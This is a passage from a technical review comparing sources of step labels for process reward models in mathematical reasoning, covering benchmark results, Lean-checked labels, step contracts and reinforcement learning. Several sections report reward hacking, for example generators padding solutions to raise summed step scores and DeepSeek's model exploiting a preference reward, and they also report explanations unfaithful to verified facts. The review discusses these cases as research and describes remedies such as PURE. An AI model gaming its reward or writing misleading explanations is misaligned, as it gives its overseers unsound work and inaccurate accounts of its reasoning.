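where $R_c$ is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and $R_i$ is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier marks only step 6. Then $R_c$ is 1, $R_i$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.65. Calling every step correct makes $R_i$ zero, and since the overall verdict is then wrong too, the reward is zero. For a sound proof, the first part of the reward requires the verifier to label every step correct.

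The table compares it with the copy trained on PRM800K for the same number of updates. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held out from the new dataset, and its score is the share of proofs on which the verifier gets every label right. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on incorrect ones.

| Benchmark | Before training | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels |
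|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, all labels right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The 14.4-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative result, because the same procedure produced the training and test labels. A verifier can score higher on the benchmark by learning which kinds of sentence tend to fail in Lean, even when those sentences are sound. If 43% of the benchmark's 100 incorrect proofs also have a misplaced first error, a perfect verifier would score only about 78%. The verifier trained on LeanPRM is close to that, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored almost the same, at 75.0%.

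The gains on the outside benchmarks are stronger evidence. IMO-GradingBench contains about 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems, with grades from human experts. Although the verifier was trained on proofs by Claude models and labels from Lean, its judgments moved closer to those of the human graders.

On ProcessBench, the new labels made almost no difference, while the PRM800K labels added almost nine points. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from a difference in labelling rules. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench marks such a step only if the omission affects the validity of the solution. In a longer training run, the verifier placed errors earlier than the human label increasingly often, with the count rising from 158 to 236 and then to 379. That fits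 their explanation, but it would also happen if the verifier had learned from sound steps mislabelled as errors. Nobody has yet examined the early flags to distinguish between the two explanations.

The new verifier was only slightly useful for choosing among proofs. Given 16 proofs of each IMO-GradingBench problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although human graders had marked only about 30% as fully correct. The new verifier's gain over chance was 3.5 percentage points on 30 problems, or about one extra problem, and it stopped growing after eight proofs per problem.

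Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, and acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the gain comes from the Lean labels and how much from training on proofs. Judge labels for 10,634 proofs would cost about $1,300 at the 3,000 tokens per solution and $40 per million tokens assumed earlier. If a verifier trained on those labels were equally good, the Lean step would add little to what the judge provides.

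### Step contracts outside mathematics

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest applying the method to other tasks where software can check part of the work, such as code with tests or scientific problems with simulators. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, pursues a similar idea without Lean. Bhat's method, PLVR, comes from the company CoreThink AI and is for tasks such as writing code and handling customer requests with software tools.

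PLVR divides a task among small operations, each with a "contract" that its output must satisfy. An operation that orders tasks must return every task it received, with each one after those it depends on. A tool call must name an existing tool and supply arguments of the right types. Another operation expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. A small language model chooses the terms, and ordinary code checks that the original words are still there in order and that every addition comes from the dictionary.

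Bhat contrasts these contracts with PRMs, including FoVer's. A generator may learn to exploit a PRM's mistakes. A contract is a fixed rule that needs no step labels, and a failed check shows which operation was responsible. But someone still has to write the rule, and a step can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, a request may name a real tool and a valid booking number but cancel the wrong customer's booking. Bhat distinguishes contracts that guarantee a property from those that only detect certain faults, and doesn't present the method as formal verification.

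PLVR raised the average accuracy of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 80.6% across a coding benchmark and three kinds of customer service. These figures leave out runs that scored exactly zero. They also don't show how much the contracts contributed, because PLVR adds several specially trained models, one with 27 billion parameters, and uses more computation for each request. Bhat's main ablation replaced the guided search for a good arrangement of operations with random choices, and the median accuracy of the resulting programs fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. Both versions kept the same typed operations, and no experiment removed the contracts.

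Bhat limits the method to tasks whose intermediate results software can check, which excludes summaries and open-ended writing. Many arguments are only partly checkable this way. In the earlier tenant example, a contract could confirm that a step quotes the lease word for word, but not that two days is too little notice.

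## How the label sources compare at finding errors

Researchers usually test a PRM in one of two ways. Best-of-N measures how often the solution the PRM picks has the right answer. The other test measures how often the PRM correctly locates the first error in a solution. The two tests can rank the same PRMs in opposite orders, so the best source of labels depends partly on the test.

### What each test measures

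A best-of-N result needs to be compared with majority voting, which requires no PRM, and with the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, which no PRM can exceed. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Across seven sets of problems, majority voting averaged 66.2% and the upper limit averaged 74.7%, so a perfect PRM would have beaten voting by only 8.5 points.

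Testing how well a method locates errors requires solutions that experts have already checked. ProcessBench has 3,400 of them, written by 12 Qwen and Llama models for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Some models start a new paragraph after every line and others rarely do, so a language model first divided the solutions into steps of similar size. The experts then looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and omissions that affect the solution's validity.

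The F1 score on ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. For example, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K located the first error in 29.8% of the 759 flawed solutions from Omni-MATH and accepted 86.3% of the 241 sound ones. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 29.8 \times 86.3}{29.8 + 86.3} = 44.3.$$

The plain average of the two accuracies would be 58.1. A PRM that accepted every solution would have a plain average of 50 but an F1 of zero. Rejecting a flawed solution but pointing to the wrong step counts as a failure. The overall score is the average F1 across the four sets of problems.

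*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, circular reasoning or a redundant step. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved over 92% of the changes.

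This design shows which kinds of error a PRM misses, but the errors GPT-4o inserted may not resemble those that generators make. The benchmark's main score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. People scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. Because the solutions come from PRM800K, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes PRMs trained on that dataset from its PRMBench comparison.

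Hard2Verify tests verifiers on 80 harder problems that Pandit and colleagues collected from ten recent olympiads. Open-ended problems, which have no short answer to check, account for 78.5% of the benchmark's solutions. The solutions contain many natural errors by strong models, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are correct throughout. The benchmark scores verifiers separately on labeling every step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error.

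In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs by Google's internal models. Experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7, but the benchmark has no step labels. The model under test sees only the problem and the proof, and sorts the proof into one of four categories from correct to incorrect. The best model in 2025, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time.

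Luong and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs using a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages on the same 30 problems. Matching averages is much easier than grading each proof correctly because mistakes on single proofs partly cancel, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof.

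### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels. Two came from sampled completions, one from a model judge and one from people. The table gives the PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
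| Completions (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The human labels did best on average, even though their dataset was the smallest. They cover only problems from MATH, but their lead over completion labels was largest on olympiad-level problems. The Qwen team's completion labels did better on grade-school problems.

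The two completion-labelled sets led to different mistakes on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located 4.0% of the errors. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's labels accepted 54.4% of the sound solutions and located 12.1% of the errors. One would expect this many false alarms if the completers had often failed to reach the correct answer from sound steps in hard problems.

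Best-of-8 gave a different order. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each PRM picked a right answer.

| Problems | Completions (*Math-Shepherd*) | Completions (Qwen team) | Model judge | People (PRM800K) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| MATH | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Minerva Math | 36.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
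| GaoKao 2023 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| College Math | 47.7 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| MMLU STEM | 69.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| Average | 64.3 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 |

The PRM trained on the Qwen team's completion labels ranked first among the PRMs, and the one trained on human labels ranked third. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels scored lower than the one trained on human labels, although Zhang and colleagues describe the human labels as the worst in this test. No PRM beat majority voting on average, and only 1.6 points separate the best PRM from the worst.

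### Why best-of-N can favour a worse error-finder

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N rewards PRMs for overlooking errors. Suppose a generator writes two solutions to the fraction problem. One is the flawed solution from earlier, which contains two sign errors but reaches the right answer, 14. The other contains one subtler mistake and reaches −14. A PRM that catches the sign errors but misses the subtler mistake picks −14 and fails the test, while a PRM that ignores the steps and picks 14 because it is a plausible answer passes.

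Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues checked correct-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand and found flawed reasoning more often as the problems got harder. They also measured how well PRMs locate the errors in ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found 3.8% of these errors and the one trained on human labels found 38.2%, yet their best-of-8 scores differ by only 0.6 points.

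An ORM provides the clearest evidence that the two tests measure different abilities. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM and PRM scored almost the same in the best-of-8 test, at 68.9% and 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where the ORM scored each partial solution separately, its F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that tuning PRMs for best-of-N pushes them towards scoring outcomes rather than individual steps. Four open PRMs gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and the lowest score largely decides a solution's rank, whether solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores or by the minimum. These PRMs therefore choose among solutions mostly by their answers.

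The cause may be completion labelling rather than tuning. Nothing remains to complete after the last step, so that step's label depends only on whether the answer is right. A PRM trained on such labels could learn to focus on the answer even if nobody had tuned it for best-of-N.

Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation between PRMScore and average best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* had the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but picked right answers 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had the highest PRMScore.

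Much of that order could be chance, because there are only seven PRMs and they all score between 72.7% and 75.1% on best-of-8. Song and colleagues also point out that PRMScore separates the PRMs far more widely than best-of-8 does. This is partly because they chose its weights to maximise the differences between models.

Best-of-N is still the right test for a PRM used to choose answers, but it is weak evidence of whether the PRM labels steps accurately. That accuracy matters more if the aim is to reward sound reasoning.

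### What the comparison leaves open

Of the four datasets in the Qwen comparison, only the team's own completion-labeled and judge-labeled sets contain the same solutions. The 6.4-point advantage of the judge labels on ProcessBench is therefore the only gap that the labels alone can explain.

The human labels in PRM800K are for solutions by a version of GPT-4, while the judge labelled solutions by Qwen models. Lightman and colleagues also chose convincing wrong solutions for labelling, which made each label more useful and may account for some of the human labels' 10-point lead over the judge. ProcessBench, the test, may favour the human labels too, because people labelled both it and PRM800K and probably drew the line between a gap and an error in similar places.

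The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also weak by current standards, with an F1 of 61.2 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues measured its F1 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify's solutions as 16.4, compared with 69.7 for GPT-5. The comparison therefore shows only that human labels were better than those of one weak judge.

Even a PRM of this size can find errors better without human labels than one trained on them. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues released learned only from labels on which the judge and the completions agreed, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. That is 17 points above the PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, although Zhang's PRM also had far more training data.

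### How well models found errors in 2026

In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from two companies as judges, using the same instructions they gave their trained verifiers. Both companies have since released newer models. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench, balanced accuracy on whole solutions in Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, the share of first errors found in PRMBench, and the share of LeanPRM-Bench proofs with every label right.

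| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 47.1 | 75.3 |

All four are far better at finding errors than the judge in the Qwen comparison. Their advantage over small trained verifiers depends on the benchmark. On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 83.0, close to the Claude models and above GPT-5.6 Sol. On Hard2Verify it scored 63.1, about 18 points below the weakest of the four. ProcessBench no longer distinguishes well between strong judges and small verifiers trained on similar data.

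The prompts were different, so these scores do not show a decline from o1-mini's 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024 or GPT-5's 89.7 on Hard2Verify in 2025. When Pandit and colleagues had models label every step instead of naming only the first wrong one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point gap between scores from different papers may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

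In the same study, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 at labelling steps on its highest reasoning setting, up from 61.5 on its lowest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain. Rahman and colleagues had found a large benefit from voting, so the value of repeated checks seems to depend on the judge and the material.

Scores on PRMBench are low and very similar, which suggests a problem with the test as well as the models. About 24% of its items contain redundant or circular steps. A judge asked whether each step is correct may reasonably accept a redundant one, which PRMBench counts as a miss. This could explain up to 24 points of the shortfall, but not all of it.

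On LeanPRM-Bench, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. A small verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained for longer, partly on earlier versions of their data, produced labels that exactly matched the benchmark's on eight of these. It may have either found errors that the larger models missed or learned the benchmark's rules. In at least one case, the label depends on the rule that the last step of an unfinished proof is incorrect.

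The trained verifier also missed mistakes. One proof relies on an algebraic identity that is false because a coefficient is wrong. All four commercial models rejected the step with this identity, but the trained verifier accepted it.

### How labelling rules change the rankings

Benchmarks differ in what counts as an error, especially when a step is true but the solution doesn't justify it. They also differ in how they treat the steps after an error.

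| Benchmark | True step without enough justification | Steps after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | wrong only if the gap affects the solution's validity | not scored |
| PRMBench | wrong if a necessary condition is missing | wrong only if faulty themselves |
| Hard2Verify | wrong | wrong if they depend on the error |
| LeanPRM-Bench | wrong | all wrong |

A verifier that makes no mathematical mistakes can still lose many points on ProcessBench if it applies a stricter rule than the benchmark does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a verifier catches every error but also rejects correct steps that lack justification. If such steps came before the first error in 20% of the flawed solutions and appeared in 15% of the sound ones, the verifier would name the wrong step in those flawed solutions and reject those sound ones. Its accuracy would be 80% on flawed solutions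 and 85% on sound ones, for an F1 of 82.4.

The rule for labeling steps after an error can matter even more. If a ten-step solution has an error in step 4 and every later step calculates correctly from the wrong number, PRMBench would mark only step 4 as wrong. A verifier that follows LeanPRM's rule would mark steps 4 through 10 as wrong, so it would disagree with PRMBench on six steps even though it had located the error correctly. For this reason, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used only the position of the first error, instead of PRMScore, on PRMBench.

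These rules may explain why training on PRM800K gave better results on ProcessBench than training on Lean labels, but worse results on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's harder problems and longer proofs could also explain the difference, because they resemble the Lean training data more closely. Relabelling a sample of ProcessBench under the stricter rule would help test these explanations, because the solutions would stay the same.

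### Missing comparisons on the same solutions

A fair comparison would label one set of solutions with every method and train the same model on each version. Zhang and colleagues did this for labels from completions and labels from a judge, but their human labels cover other solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared Lean labels with human labels, but the two sets cover different problems. They had a judge check a sample of the Lean labels, but did not train a verifier on judge or human labels for the same proofs. FoVer's training steps are in formal notation, so its results don't show how its labels would compare with human labels on English solutions.

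PRM800K would be a cheap place to start, since its solutions already have human labels and known answers. By the earlier estimates, relabeling all 75,000 solutions would cost about $9,000 with a strong current judge and about $33,000 with completions by small models. However, the judge may have been trained on the human labels, which have been public since 2023.

New proofs would avoid that problem and allow a comparison with Lean labels, but human labels for them would be expensive. Hard2Verify's 200 solutions took over 500 hours of human work. A set of that size would be large enough to measure how often each method's labels are right, but probably too small to train a separate PRM on each kind of label.

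## Whether step labels improve training

A PRM can be good at finding errors and still be of little use for training a generator. The best-known evidence for this comes from DeepSeek, which trained a leading reasoning model in January 2025 without rewarding any individual step. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
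- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and manual labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the generator finds text that scores well without being good. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the training process.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper acknowledges that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but reports that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no scores with and without a PRM, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It also notes that these failures don't prove the approach can't work.

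### Training on final answers alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without labels on its reasoning steps. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program rewarded right answers or code that passed its tests, with a further reward for using the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

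This shows that large gains on problems with checkable answers don't require step labels, though step labels might still have added to them. In *Math-Shepherd*'s much smaller experiment, step rewards raised accuracy about two points above that reached with an outcome reward model (ORM).

Training on answers also requires a model that sometimes gets them right. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 independent attempts is right 93% of the time. At a 1% success rate, that falls to 15%, so most groups of attempts contain no right answer to learn from. Guo and colleagues found that their early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME. They attribute this to the models' tendency to repeat themselves in long responses, but a shortage of right answers may have contributed. Gan and colleagues argue for step scores on the grounds that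 these can distinguish one failed attempt from another, which matters mainly when few or no attempts succeed.

### How much information outcomes contain

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when the learner works from a fixed set of recorded solutions, learning from outcomes need not take far more data than learning from step labels, even though a single result has to account for every step. In their model, each step has a hidden reward and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner picks the reward function from a set $\mathcal{R}$ whose summed step rewards best fit the observed outcomes.

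If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's estimate of a new generator's average reward is wrong by at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded solutions, and $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the new generator's behaviour. $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new generator takes a given step in a given situation to how often the recorded generator did.

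$C$ compares single steps instead of whole solutions. Suppose the recorded generator chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, the new generator always takes the first option, and the choices don't affect later situations. The new generator takes the first option twice as often at each step, so $C$ is 2. But it produces the full sequence of 20 first options about a million times as often, and earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on this much larger ratio.

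The result is less reassuring for language models. When a model writes text, each situation includes everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation. By the last step, $C$ compares whole solutions, and in the example it rises from 2 to about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss models that generate text token by token. The guarantee then requires so much data that it gives little practical guidance about either kind of supervision. The factor $H^{3/2}$ also makes the required number of solutions grow with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps.

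Outcome supervision can also be much harder when the learner has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient algorithm for many such problems, but they also construct a two-step problem where any method using outcomes alone needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $d$, the number of unknown parameters in the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with $d^2$.

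Both papers measure success by total reward. If the reward is given for a correct final answer, the theorems cover how fast a generator learns to give correct answers, not whether its steps are valid.

### Whether learning to solve teaches a model to check

Step labels would also be less necessary if models learned to check steps as a by-product of learning to solve problems. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is PRM Necessary?* that they do. When asked to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reached F1 scores of 83.5 and 83.7. The best PRM in the comparison, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 78.3.

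This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on answers. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, also learned from written examples and from rewards for helpfulness and safety. Both reasoning models write out their checks before giving a verdict, while the PRM does not.

Feng and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. By their counts, QwQ judged 83% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 72% on the others. Difficulty may explain much of this gap, because harder problems are also harder to check.

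Their most direct evidence is a training run that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with no instruction training, and rewarded it only for solving problems. The model's accuracy and ProcessBench scores rose together, and on the two easier problem sets the ProcessBench scores rose sharply within the first 80 training steps. Some of that early gain may come from learning to follow instructions and give a verdict in the requested form.

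Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found the opposite with a different starting model. They trained Qwen3-4B on 19,200 problems, again rewarding only final answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at checking. Its score on LeanPRM-Bench went from 48.2 to 48.3, and its scores on the four outside benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The same number of updates on step labels from either people or Lean improved its checking on all five benchmarks.

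The two results are compatible if learning to solve problems improves checking only early in training. Qwen3-4B had already been through reasoning training and began with a ProcessBench score of 74.3, so it may have been past that stage. Testing both abilities throughout one long run from a base model would help settle this.

A model that checks other solutions well may still be a poor source of rewards for its own training. Feng and colleagues had QwQ judge 64 of its own solutions to each of several competition problems. On one problem, it accepted 55 solutions, of which 2 had the right answer, so using its verdicts as rewards would have rewarded 53 wrong solutions.

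### Step rewards without step labels

Some methods address DeepSeek's objections by calculating step rewards from outcomes. Setlur and colleagues reward progress, $V^{\mu}_t - V^{\mu}_{t-1}$, as measured by a separate model $\mu$, which they call the prover. They trained verifiers to predict this quantity. Search guided by these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. They also report that rewards from a well-chosen prover lead the generator to explore more useful approaches during reinforcement learning.

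Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that training on accurately measured progress leads to the same best generator as training on outcomes, no matter which prover is used to measure it. Rewarding the value of each step instead can lead to a worse generator.

When the rewards are added up over a whole solution, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus the starting value. In the flawed fraction solution from the first section, the chance of success rose from 0.80 to 1.00, so the total is 0.20. A solution with no sign errors that reaches the same answer also gets 0.20. The generator can learn from progress rewards which steps helped, but their total doesn't favour the sound solution.

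The prover still affects how quickly the generator learns. If the prover never completes an unfinished solution correctly, all the progress comes at the last step and the method becomes outcome supervision.

PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, gets step rewards from a reward model that is itself a language model. The reward compares the probability $\pi_\phi$ that this model gives to a step with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from a reference model:

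$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. If the reward model gives a step a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the logarithm of their ratio is 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, it is −1.6. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the idea to AI agents, uses the previous version of the generator as the reference model.

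These rewards need no step labels because the logarithms for the steps add up to the logarithm for the whole solution. Training raises this total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others, and the formula divides the total among the steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how PRIME keeps training its reward model on the outcomes of new solutions during reinforcement learning. The reward model can therefore adapt as the generator changes, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed one.

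The reward model is trained only on outcomes, so it can still reward an invalid step that tends to lead to the right answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* notes that the model also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong.

In one test, further training on step labels did not improve how well process reward models chose among solutions to MATH problems. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had first trained the models on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems. The labels might still have improved error detection, because this kind of test, called best-of-N, often fails to reward accurate step judgments.

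### How a generator can exploit step scores

A PRM's mistakes do more harm in reinforcement learning than in a benchmark. If a PRM overrates one kind of step, that kind may rarely appear in a test set, but a generator rewarded for such steps will learn to write more of them.

Adding up step scores makes the reward particularly easy to exploit. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that each score 0.95, for a total of 2.85. A flawed one has four harmless steps at 0.90 and one serious error at 0.10, for a total of 3.70. The generator gets a higher reward for the flawed solution, and could increase it further by adding lines that restate the problem.

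*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a remedy, PURE, which scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. The sound solution then gets 0.95 and the flawed one 0.10. Padding no longer raises the score, but a generator might learn to write fewer steps, since each one could get a low score. Progress rewards also remove the incentive to pad if progress is measured accurately, because a step that changes nothing gets no reward. However, a model that predicts each step's progress separately can still overrate many steps.

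DeepSeek documented that its model exploited a learned reward during training, although that reward judged general helpfulness rather than reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues found that training for too long on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage. This limit doesn't correct the reward's mistakes, but it gives the generator less time to learn to exploit them.

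The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 guards against a related problem, in which a verifier earns rewards for reporting faults that don't exist. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback is easier to exploit the less it depends on independent evidence.

### Formal checks as rewards

A proof assistant provides independent evidence about each step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun reward a generator according to whether Lean accepts each tactic. This avoids most of DeepSeek's objections because each tactic is a clearly defined step, Lean checks whether it is acceptable, and there is no learned reward model to exploit.

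Even with exact checks, a generator can exploit the reward, because a tactic can be valid but useless. A generator rewarded for each accepted tactic could prove $1 = 1$ over and over. The reward therefore also has to depend on finishing the theorem or on whether a tactic brings the proof closer to completion.

Rewarding ordinary mathematical writing in this way is harder. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* by Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) as an example of using formal verification to train reasoning in natural language. Any such method has to translate the text into formal statements, and translation errors are more serious when they affect rewards. Penalising every unproved step would discourage some sound reasoning and could push the generator toward steps that are easy to formalise. It could also learn to write vague steps that the translator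 turns into easy theorems.

### Better answers and sounder reasoning

The case for step labels is weak if only the final answer matters, which is what most of this evidence measures, but stronger if the reasoning matters too. In DeepMind's experiments, imitating human-written solutions greatly reduced trace error while barely changing final-answer error. This shows that two generators with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how sound their reasoning is, although the imitation training didn't use step labels.

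Rewarding only the answer also lets the generator write reasoning that people find hard to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues therefore trained DeepSeek-R1 with an added reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Readers who have to check the reasoning may find that loss acceptable.

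Answer checking isn't available for proofs. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a reliable verifier and describe reinforcement learning on other tasks as an open problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 later trained a generator on proofs, but its verifier scores whole proofs instead of steps, so the benefit of labelling each step remains unclear. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their step-level verifiers to train proof generators, but have not yet done so.

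### Whether sound steps show how a model reached its answer

Rewarding a model for valid steps doesn't ensure that those steps are faithful to how it reached its answer. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) examines a related gap by training small language models whose explanations are supposed to reflect an outside checker's verdict.

One method adds a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations over the explanation and predicts what the checker found. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the model learns to store the checker's result in those activations. In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether the checker, Lean, had accepted a short proof. It was right 100% of the time, compared with about 50% without this training.

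They then paired proofs that Lean accepts with explanations of why a proof fails, and proofs that Lean rejects with explanations of why a proof works. The classifier's output matched the explanation every time and the proof in only 1% of cases. The activations encoded the explanation's verdict, even when it was wrong about the proof.

A second experiment used computer programs, and the checker's findings were facts such as running time. The classifier recovered these facts with 98.6% accuracy, but the written explanations often described other programs. For a sorting program whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model gave the correct running time in a separate structured field, but its explanation said that the program "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". Only about 18% of the explanations the researchers reviewed stated the correct running time,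 compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

Weighting the classifier's predictions up to 10,000 times more heavily in training made no difference, because that part of training never rewards the words the model writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest reinforcement learning that checks the written claims directly, which is closer to what step rewards do.

The researchers deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the programs, which partly accounts for the mismatched text. They use "unfaithful" to mean that the explanation and the verified facts describe different programs, and don't claim to show how the model reached its answers. The result is a reason not to treat information inside a model as evidence that its explanation is accurate, but it doesn't show that models trained with step rewards hide their real reasoning.

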